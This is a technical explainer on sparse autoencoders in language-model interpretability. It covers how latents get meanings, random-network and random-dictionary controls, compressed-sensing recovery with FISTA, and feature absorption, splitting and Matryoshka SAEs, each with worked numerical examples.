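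Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee the right atoms. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional vectors by adding up an average of 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This test is severe because it has only five dimensions per active feature, compared with about fourteen in the Gemma SAE above. I would still not take an explained variance of 0.7 as evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

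### How a latent gets a meaning

Looking only at the inputs that activate a latent most can mislead, because the latent may respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to various unrelated things when it is weakly active. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled the whole range of activation strengths. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent is active. That share is 98% where the latent is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active.

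One member of the team also scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis.

Reading examples by hand is impractical for thousands of latents, so researchers automate it with a method that OpenAI developed for neurons. A language model reads passages marked with the latent's strength on each token and writes a description, such as "legal terminology". A model then uses only the description to predict how strongly the latent responds to passages it hasn't seen. The description's score measures how closely the predicted strengths match the actual ones. Newer versions use less compute by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a passage activates the latent.

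Interventions can test what a latent does, which can't be determined from a description of when it is active. They also provide more independent evidence, because the SAE's training never uses the later parts of the network. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model a list of numbers and fixed the latent at its maximum, the model continued in Arabic script.

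Interventions can also show that a label is too narrow. He et al. searched Qwen3-4B for a latent associated with refusing harmful requests, then added its atom to the residual stream. On one set of prompts, the model then refused 95% of harmful requests, up from 69%, but also 52% of harmless ones, up from 3%. Adding a random latent's atom instead cut refusals of harmful requests to 2%. The chosen latent is clearly related to refusing, but much less to whether a request is harmful.

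A latent's meaning can also be inferred from the weights, without running any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) list the tokens that a latent promotes by converting its atom into next-word scores, as Tuomi did with difference vectors. They list the tokens that activate it by multiplying its encoder direction by the token embeddings. They count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and a few tokens dominate its scores.

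About a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2 SAEs pass this test on the output side. The exact share depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but the pattern across layers is fairly stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the early layers promote a coherent set of tokens, while over half do in the last layer. The pattern is reversed on the input side, where many early latents respond to particular tokens but hardly any do after the first third of the model.

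Latents that fail the test may still have a specific function. Using the weights of the next attention layer, Liu and Deng found latents that affect which earlier tokens the network attends to. They checked both kinds of prediction by setting latents to zero. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic latent did. Removing a latent that directs attention changed the attention pattern far more than removing its counterpart did, with a median ratio of at least 43 for latents that focus a token's attention on a few targets and at least 9 for latents that attract attention from other tokens. A description based on the text around such a latent would probably not mention its effect on attention.

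### Random networks and random dictionaries

One control is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. If its latents get descriptions as convincing as those from a trained network, the descriptions can't be evidence of what a network learned in training. Bricken and colleagues ran this control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

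Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on larger models. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, and trained TopK SAEs on both the trained and random versions. The smallest random models had lower automatic description scores than the trained models, but the larger random models had scores close to those of the trained ones. To check the scoring, they also replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance.

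The likely reason is that a random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time. An SAE can therefore find latents for individual tokens, which are easy to describe correctly (for example, "activates on the word 'file'"). Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. The number grew from layer to layer in trained models, as it should if later layers hold more abstract features, but not in random models.

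Researchers replied in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ... news?* Some accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring, and one offered to bet that latents from random networks are of much lower quality. Heap and colleagues don't really disagree, since they claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned. The result also does little to weaken the evidence from interventions, because a random network has no sensible behaviour for a latent to change.

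In a more worrying comparison, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but fixed the dictionary's atoms at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a second version, they let the atoms move but kept each one's cosine with its random starting direction at or above 0.8. This second version came close to ordinary SAEs on every measure, with an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 and a description score of 0.88 against 0.90. It did equally well at editing facts, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

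I think the second version is less random than it sounds. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any other direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning, since two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully fixed dictionary is the cleaner control, and it did much worse at reconstruction (0.58) and at editing (about 0.6, against 0.73).

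However, the fixed dictionary matched the ordinary SAE at detecting a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single latent. Its encoder could still learn when each latent should be active, and for almost any concept, a few of the 70,000 latents will track it. So finding a latent for a given concept is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

Small gaps in these scores are hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times and found that two single description scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. The scores also couldn't distinguish four variants of the same design. Two other standard benchmarks had a worse problem than noise, because an SAE's results on them could decline as it trained.

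Random atoms do fail one test that many learned atoms pass. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution from an image model, then separately removed that of the best-matching latent in another SAE. When both SAEs had learned their atoms, the two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. This never happened when the second SAE had random atoms. But the test more or less requires the two atoms to have a cosine of roughly 0.87 or more, and random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that closely aligned. The result for learned atoms is more informative because it shows that independently trained SAEs often learn matching atoms with similar effects, but also that many atoms have no such match.

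## Recovering features in combinations not seen in training

If a network represents a purple triangle by adding its directions for purple and triangle, a tool that has learned both directions should be able to recover them from the sum, even if it was trained only on purple squares and red triangles. Mathematicians studying compressed sensing worked out the conditions for such recovery two decades ago. Experiments on artificial data suggest that SAEs often fail to recover features in new combinations, mainly because they learn the wrong directions.

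### Why a sparse sum can be undone

The SAE example in the previous section had three atoms, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.6, 0.8) and d3 = (−0.6, −0.8), and the input (1.4, 0.8), which is 2·d1 + 1·d2. Recovering the strengths from the input means solving two equations with three unknowns. Since 1.2·d1 + d2 + d3 is zero, adding any multiple of (1.2, 1, 1) to the strengths gives the same input, so (3.2, 2, 1) and infinitely many other codes fit as well as (2, 1, 0). But if at most two strengths can be non-zero and none can be negative, (2, 1, 0) is the only solution.

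In general, suppose that at most k strengths are non-zero and that two different codes give the same vector. Subtracting one code from the other leaves a code with at most 2k non-zero entries whose atoms add up to zero. If no such code exists, the sparse answer is unique. (The three atoms fail this test, and only the ban on negative strengths rescues them.)

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a way to measure how safely a dictionary passes. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if adding up a few of its atoms roughly preserves the length of the code:

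(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖² for every z with at most s non-zero entries

Here z is a code, Dz is the sum of the atoms weighted by that code, and δ is the smallest number that makes the statement true. Perpendicular atoms of length 1 have δ = 0. If δ is below 1 for s = 2k, no code with 1 to 2k non-zero entries can produce a zero vector, so every code with k non-zero entries is recoverable in principle.

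Nobody can find the sparse code by trying every combination of features, because there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million. Candes and Tao proved that under a somewhat stricter condition, the sparse code is also the one with the smallest total strength, which an ordinary optimisation algorithm can find.

Random directions satisfy these conditions with high probability if the space has enough dimensions. It is unknown whether a language model's directions do. Calculating δ is intractable for large dictionaries, and related features may well have directions much closer together than random ones.

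All of this concerns recovering the code, which is a separate problem from recovering the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that recovering the dictionary is impossible for features that always occur together.

### Linearly encoded but not linearly readable

The proofs by Garg and colleagues put formulas to the gap between encoding features linearly and reading them with a linear probe. For M features with k active at once, the necessary number of dimensions grows like

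- k·ln(M/k) if any decoding method is allowed
- (k²/ln k)·ln(M/k) if each feature has to be readable with one dot product.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active. Non-linear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096, which is more than enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

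These numbers are rough because the theorems leave out constant factors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, non-linear recovery became reliable at about twice the formula's value, which would mean 1,800 dimensions here. The linear requirement also applies to a probe that must work on every possible combination of 100 features. Real text contains a tiny fraction of those combinations, so a probe can do well on the ones that occur.

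Garg and colleagues also proved that the limit still holds for a probe with a bias and a ReLU when features are either on or off. This matters for SAEs because each latent's encoder is that kind of probe.

The three atoms show how a probe can be perfect on familiar combinations but poor on a new one. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The dot product with (1, 0.75) is z1 on the first pairing and −1.2·z3 on the second, so applying a ReLU gives the correct strength of feature 1 on both. On the missing pairing, the dot product is z1 − 1.2·z3, which is too low. If the strengths are uniformly random between 0 and 1, a probe that uses this output to check whether feature 1 is above 0.5 is right 100% of the time on the training pairings and 60% on the new one. All its errors are misses, which would be worse than false alarms if feature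 1 were a warning sign.

### Solving each input afresh

FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, avoids the problem by solving an optimisation problem for each input. It looks for the code that minimises

½·‖x − Dz‖² + λ·(|z1| + |z2| + ... + |zM|)

This is almost the loss that an SAE minimises in training, but here the dictionary is fixed and only the strengths for one input change. They all start at zero, and each round has three steps:

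1. Rebuild x from the current strengths and calculate the error.
2. Take the dot product of the error with every atom, and change each atom's strength by a fraction η of the result.
3. Move every strength towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

The "fast" part is momentum: each round starts from a point slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last change.

This example uses the input (1.4, 0.8) again, with η = 0.5, λ = 0.1, no negative strengths and, for simplicity, no momentum. In the first round, only atom 1 has a positive dot product with the error, and its strength becomes 0.65. The remaining error, (0.75, 0.8), points partly along atom 2, so atom 2 gets a strength of 0.045 in the second round. The strengths eventually settle at 1.75, 0.75 and 0. The first two are each 0.25 too low because of shrinkage, and reducing λ to 0.01 cuts the shortfall to 0.025.

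For 2·d1 + 1·d3, the same steps give 1.75, 0 and 0.75. The SAE's encoder gave 0.8 instead of 2 for latent 1 on this input. FISTA is equally accurate on both inputs because it has no training data that could favor some pairings over others.

FISTA's drawback is the amount of computation it needs, typically 100 to 300 iterations per input, each involving the whole dictionary, while an SAE's encoder needs a single pass. Statisticians call the single-pass approach amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

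O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's encoder always has an amortisation gap if it must handle every sparse combination, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs are a linear function of x, so they can vary in only as many dimensions as x has, and the correct codes need more. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is in practice, and it applies only to one-layer encoders. O'Neill and colleagues found that an encoder with extra layers produced more interpretable latents on GPT-2 activations.

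### Withholding a pairing

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much this matters for new combinations of features. They made artificial activation vectors by summing known random directions, so they could compare every result with the ground truth. The smallest version had three features in two dimensions. The training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the pairing of 1 with 3 appeared only in the test.

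The larger versions had between 50 and 10,000 features, typically with ten active at once. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other nine came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. The second-half features all appeared in training, but never alongside feature 1. A classifier then had to decide from the recovered code whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. In training, a classifier can do fairly well by tracking the features that usually accompany feature 1, and this split penalises that shortcut.

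In the three-feature version, the SAE failed on the pairing left out of training. Adding a layer of 256 units to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect on the training pairings but didn't help with the new one. The SAE encoded every test point as one of the training pairings.

FISTA with the true directions reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, regardless of the number of features. So the vectors contain the information needed to recover the features, and the failure must come from the SAE's encoder, its dictionary or both.

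To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They also learned a dictionary without an SAE, by alternating between running FISTA with the current atoms and adjusting the atoms to reduce the error. To score each method, they matched its latents to the true features and averaged the correlations between their strengths:

| Dictionary | How the code is found | Typical correlation |
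|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Learned by alternating | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |

The better algorithm made little difference with the SAE's atoms, which pointed in the wrong directions. Tuning λ helped somewhat, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 in one case with 5,000 features, but the result stayed far below what FISTA achieved with the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle.

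That conclusion seems right for most of the SAEs they tested, with two reservations. One is about TopK SAEs. With 100 features, their atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and the correlation for their codes on new combinations was 0.87 in one experiment but levelled off at 0.35–0.45 in another. It is therefore unclear whether TopK SAEs have the same problem with 100 features.

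The other reservation is that every method of learning a dictionary failed in the larger tests. With 5,000 features, the learned atoms had cosine similarities of only 0.2–0.35 with the true ones. A TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct. The alternating method's correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

But these tests used 5,000 training examples, so with 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appeared in about five examples. That is very little to learn a direction from. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 features. There, 1,000 examples were enough for the alternating method to reach 0.98, while the SAEs barely improved with 100,000, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse. Lack of data therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' failure with 100 features, but it could explain much of the failure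 with thousands. (The TopK SAE that recovered 99.9% of 3,200 equally common directions in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment suggests that large dictionaries aren't hopeless.)

Wrong atoms also don't fully explain why the SAEs did worse on new combinations than on old ones. When the alternating method learned a poor dictionary, it did about equally badly on both, so the SAEs have an additional problem with composition.

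### Real activations and the comparison with probes

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how useful the codes are. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vector | 92.21% | 95.62% |
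| SAE code | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA code, dictionary learned by alternating | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The differences on Pythia are too small to mean much. On Gemma, where the dictionary had 16,384 atoms, the FISTA codes beat the SAE codes on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. This shows that FISTA is practical with a dictionary of that size. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so the result doesn't test composition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural language.

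They present their results partly as a reply to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAE codes with raw activations on 113 classification datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, since a classifier that starts from meaningful latents should have less to learn. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve test results on average. Under ordinary conditions, SAE probes beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text instead of its value at the last token, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

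In one exception, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences was better than an ordinary probe at spotting mislabelled examples in a grammar dataset, although an ordinary probe could also reveal that the dataset had errors.

Combinations missing from the training data can't explain most of these results. SAEs gave no advantage in the tests with ordinary, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, where the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Only eight datasets deliberately changed the texts between training and test, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on these eight.

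One of the eight looks like a problem of composition. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one latent did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent apparently represents "living room, in English" rather than a concept that combines with any language. One would expect this failure from a dictionary that has one atom for a combination where it should have two separate atoms. But this is only one latent, and the SAE had presumably seen plenty of French, so the case differs from a pairing that never occurred in training.

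The more general claim, that SAEs do badly because their atoms are wrong, could apply to all 113 datasets. The Gemma results support it a little, since a different sparse code did as well as the raw activations. However, that comparison changed both the dictionary and the encoder, so it can't show which was responsible for the difference.

Another, simpler explanation is that a linear probe uses the labels to learn which direction separates the two classes, whereas an SAE is trained without them. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a slight advantage over a probe. An SAE can therefore do worse than a probe even when its dictionary is right, and a good probe score doesn't show that the network's features are linearly readable in every combination. In the artificial tests with up to 500 features, linear probes reached 83% on the new combinations,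 compared with 92% for FISTA with a learned dictionary.

### Supplying the features by hand

If learning the dictionary is the hard part, one option is to give the SAE labels for the features that are present. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026). They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes, sitting, and being on a boat, and collected the text encoder's output vectors.

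The SAE has no encoder. Each concept has its own block of ten numbers in the code. The block is zero for prompts without the concept and has the same values for all prompts with it. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct the vectors, which amounts to learning one fixed vector per concept and adding up the vectors for the concepts in each prompt.

El Harzli and colleagues left some combinations out of the training prompts. For instance, some scenes never included a character with both blond hair and blue eyes. They took the code for a brown-haired, blue-eyed character in such a scene, replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, and generated an image from the result. The hair colour had changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected by eye.

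This is good evidence that hair colour contributes a reusable vector to the text encoder's output, at least in scenes like these. El Harzli and colleagues note that hair colour may be an easy case, and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. Their experiment builds a vector from known concepts, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test looks for unknown concepts in an existing vector. This avoids having to learn a dictionary without labels, but only for concepts that someone has listed.

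## Why sparsity merges some concepts and splits others

Many of the SAEs in the last section learned the wrong directions, only partly because of a lack of data. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a dictionary of wrong directions sometimes scores better on this than the network's own features would. More data can't help in such a case. The SAE may merge separate concepts, such as "red" and "square", into one latent, or its latent for a general concept may fail to activate on particular cases of that concept.

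### The cost of a red square

Suppose a network represents red and square by perpendicular directions r and s, each of length 1. The activation vector for a red square is r + s. A dictionary could contain r and s as separate atoms, or the merged atom (r + s)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the atom its required length of 1.

| Atoms | Strengths for a red square | Active latents (L0) | Total strength (L1) |
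|---|---|---|---|
| r and s | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (r + s)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, so they have the same reconstruction error. The merged atom gives a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths.

This holds if the strengths of red and square rise and fall together. If red has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the merged atom alone leaves a squared error of 0.125, and removing that error takes a second latent, so the L0 advantage is gone. The L1 penalty is still lower with the merged atom, because combining it with r gives a total strength of 1.21, compared with 1.5 for r and s.

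The dictionary also needs enough atoms to give each combination its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two per input. A larger one might learn all nine combinations and use one per input. The larger SAE would have the lower loss, but its latents would correspond less closely to the network's own parts.

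### Toy experiments with composed features

In 2024, Evan Anders and colleagues tested whether SAEs do this. Their artificial data had four features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes, and every input had one colour and one shape. They trained a tiny network to compress the features into two dimensions. The network placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained SAEs on the network's activation vectors.

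When the colour and shape in an input always had equal strength, most latents pointed along the diagonals, which represent combinations of the two. Only one of five SAEs found a direction for any individual feature. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently, with almost every learning rate and penalty that Anders and colleagues tried.

Commenters objected that the SAE has no access to the axes the experimenters had in mind. In the first experiment, every activation vector lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the main axes of the data, and an SAE that finds them has succeeded. Anders accepted this objection.

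The commenters made the same objection to the second experiment, but it seems weaker there because independent strengths spread the activation vectors evenly over a square, so they vary equally in all directions and have no main axes. The L1 penalty explains the result better. For an input with colour strength a and shape strength b, atoms along the intended axes have a total strength of a + b, while atoms along the diagonals have a total of √2 times the larger of the two. If both strengths are uniformly random between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and 0.94, so the average penalty is slightly lower for the diagonals even though the strengths are independent.

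By the same arithmetic, an input with only a colour has a sparsity penalty of a with the intended, separate atoms and 1.41a with the diagonal ones. If more than about a fifth of the inputs contained a single feature, the intended atoms would have the lower average penalty. How much merging to expect in a real SAE therefore depends on how often concepts appear without their usual companions, and these experiments can't establish that for language.

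### A parent and its child

Red and square can each occur alone, but some concepts always occur with a more general one. For example, whenever the word "short" occurs, so does a word that starts with S. Let p be the direction for the parent concept, "starts with S", and c the direction for the child concept, "short". The two directions are again perpendicular and of length 1. The vector for "short" is p + c, and the vector for another S-word, such as "sand", is p plus directions of its own, which the table leaves out.

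| Word | Strengths with atoms p and c | Strengths with atoms p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

With the second dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short", and the atom for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The encoder can easily produce it, because a dot product with p − c is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

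Splitting follows from the same arithmetic when the children cover every case of the parent. A punctuation mark is always a comma, a full stop, a question mark or some other particular mark. Once each of these has an atom that includes the direction for punctuation, a general punctuation latent has nothing left to do, and a large dictionary may not contain one. (Some lost parents return in still larger SAEs, which the next section discusses.)

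Splitting is often harmless. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a researcher can easily use both. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks correct on most examples.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss. They considered a family of SAEs in which the "short" atom includes a fraction δ of the parent's direction, and the parent latent becomes weaker on "short" by the same fraction. Every SAE in the family reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The average L1 cost of the two latents is

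p₁₁·(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both parent and child, and p₁₀ is the share with the parent alone. If these are 1% and 4%, the cost falls from 0.06 with no absorption (δ = 0) to 0.05 with full absorption (δ = 1). The proof lets the "short" atom grow longer as it absorbs more. With atoms of fixed length, full absorption saves about 0.59 per occurrence of the child instead of 1, but the cost still falls steadily as δ rises.

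Small sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data with four perpendicular features recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, while the latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct.

Absorption can also be partial. If the parent's strength varies a little, the SAE uses the parent latent to make small corrections. In one example, the latent's strength was 0.22 when the correct value was 1.00, and 0 when the correct value was 0.75. Partial absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In an example where this happened in 5% of cases, the parent latent's strength was 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

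### First letters in a real model

Spelling is a convenient test in a language model because the correct answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at that word. They then looked in each of hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent closest to each probe. No SAE performed as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the first-letter latents gave few false alarms but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed few words but gave many false alarms.

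One SAE on layer 3 had a good latent for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a perfect classifier scores 1). It was active on most S-words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. Instead, a second latent that responded to variants of "short" was active. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent was about five times as strong on this word, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

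To test whether the model used this hidden component, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent's contribution. This reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent's contribution did. They then took the S direction out of the atom, and removing what was left had no significant effect. This is strong evidence for absorption in this case, since it shows that the model relied on the atom's S component.

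For a broader count, they took the words that a probe classified correctly and counted how often all the main latents for that letter were inactive while another latent had the largest effect on the spelling by a clear margin. That latent's cosine with the probe also had to exceed 0.025, which is barely above the typical value for two random directions in this model, so the test depends mostly on the measured effect. The test probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the spelling information to a later position.

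By this measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, as the calculation predicts. They warn against relying on a single latent to detect something like deceptive behaviour, since it may miss cases where the dictionary has a more specific latent.

### Taking latents apart

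If large SAEs merge concepts, we should be able to separate them again. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE instead of on activation vectors. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents for each atom.

The atom of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E meta-latent looks like the first-letter absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for Android decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

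Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions are informative by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing each meta-latent's atom with the nearest atom from that small SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

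These results show that many latents in large SAEs share directions, but they are weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the network's real parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so its decompositions miss almost half of the variation among them. It also has its own sparsity constraint, which can merge and split concepts just as the original SAE's can.

### Latents that are active together

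Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for composition in the sparse codes instead of the atoms. For each pair of latents, they counted the tokens on which both were active and divided by the number on which at least one was active. They then linked high-scoring pairs into clusters. Most latents in their GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs didn't belong to any cluster, but a small fraction were active together much more often than expected by chance.

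In some clusters, the latents combine to represent something that neither represents alone. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responds to "some of" and another to "all of". When both are active, the text tends to be something like "many of", shifting towards "almost all of" as the second latent becomes stronger relative to the first. In GPT-2, one latent identifies the day of the week and another whether the token includes a space. Someone who interpreted each latent separately would miss the intermediate meanings in the Gemma example, but would not miss much in the GPT-2 example.

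Other clusters seem to reflect ambiguity. GPT-2 has latents for different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "you don't realise how tough this is", and several are active when the use is unclear. Their relative strengths might therefore indicate how uncertain the model is about a word's meaning. Two active latents can mean either that two concepts are present or that the model hasn't resolved which one applies, and we can't tell which from the code alone.

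The clusters became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that latents in large SAEs can mostly be interpreted one at a time. The sparsity calculation suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the wider SAEs had enough latents to use some for common combinations. Clarke and colleagues' counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

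### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The network may have circuits (groups of weights that carry out one computation) that use the Einstein direction as a unit, for instance to recall his birthplace. In that case, it would be wrong to treat the Einstein latent as a mistake and only its components as correct. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, constructed a case in which a network uses both whole concepts and their components, and no dictionary can represent both correctly.

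The imagined network represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a particular mixture of these attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to connect furry animals with allergies. The size direction may also be useful for representing houses and economies.

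The difficulty already appears with two attributes. Suppose that

elephant = 0.8·size + 0.6·greyness

and that the activation vector is exactly the elephant direction. Dot products then give 1 for elephant, 0.8 for size and 0.6 for greyness. All three readings are correct, and different circuits use them. But a code with these three strengths would produce

1·elephant + 0.8·size + 0.6·greyness

which is twice the activation vector. Halving the strengths corrects the reconstruction but makes all three readings wrong.

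A sparsity penalty would select the elephant atom and set the attributes to zero, because the elephant atom adds 1 to the penalty, while 50 attributes of equal strength add about 7 in total (50 × 0.14). A latent for size would then not activate on elephants, as in absorption. Absorption can be fixed by a dictionary with p and c, which gives both their correct strengths, but here no choice of strengths would be right for both levels.

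A diagram of the network's circuits would also be harder to follow. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary lists animals, and a circuit that recalls a fact about elephants has fifty connections if it lists attributes. A dictionary that lists both animals and attributes, each at half strength, makes both kinds of circuit hard to follow.

Critics replied that the attributes are the real units in this example, because nothing would distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. They argued that a network that had to represent tiny pink elephants would need a separate label for "elephant", and that a dictionary of labels and attributes could then describe everything. Bushnaq answered that some circuits still respond to the whole mixture, so describing the network in terms of smaller units makes those circuits unintelligible, as describing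 it in terms of neurons often does. Bushnaq thought that adding 50 dimensions for arbitrary animal labels shouldn't remove the problem as long as the circuits read directions that include the attributes.

Bushnaq shows with a thought experiment that linearly readable features need not add up to the activation vector. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, because there is little reason for separate circuits to share one set of directions, but gives no measurements.

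### Keeping the parent with Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption is a more tractable problem, because changing the loss can make it expensive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries inside one SAE. The largest version has 65,536 latents, and its main loss adds up five reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ... + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

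Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ is the reconstruction from the first 6,144, and x̂₅ is the reconstruction from all of them. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input as well as they can without the rest, so they tend to learn general concepts that are useful for many inputs.

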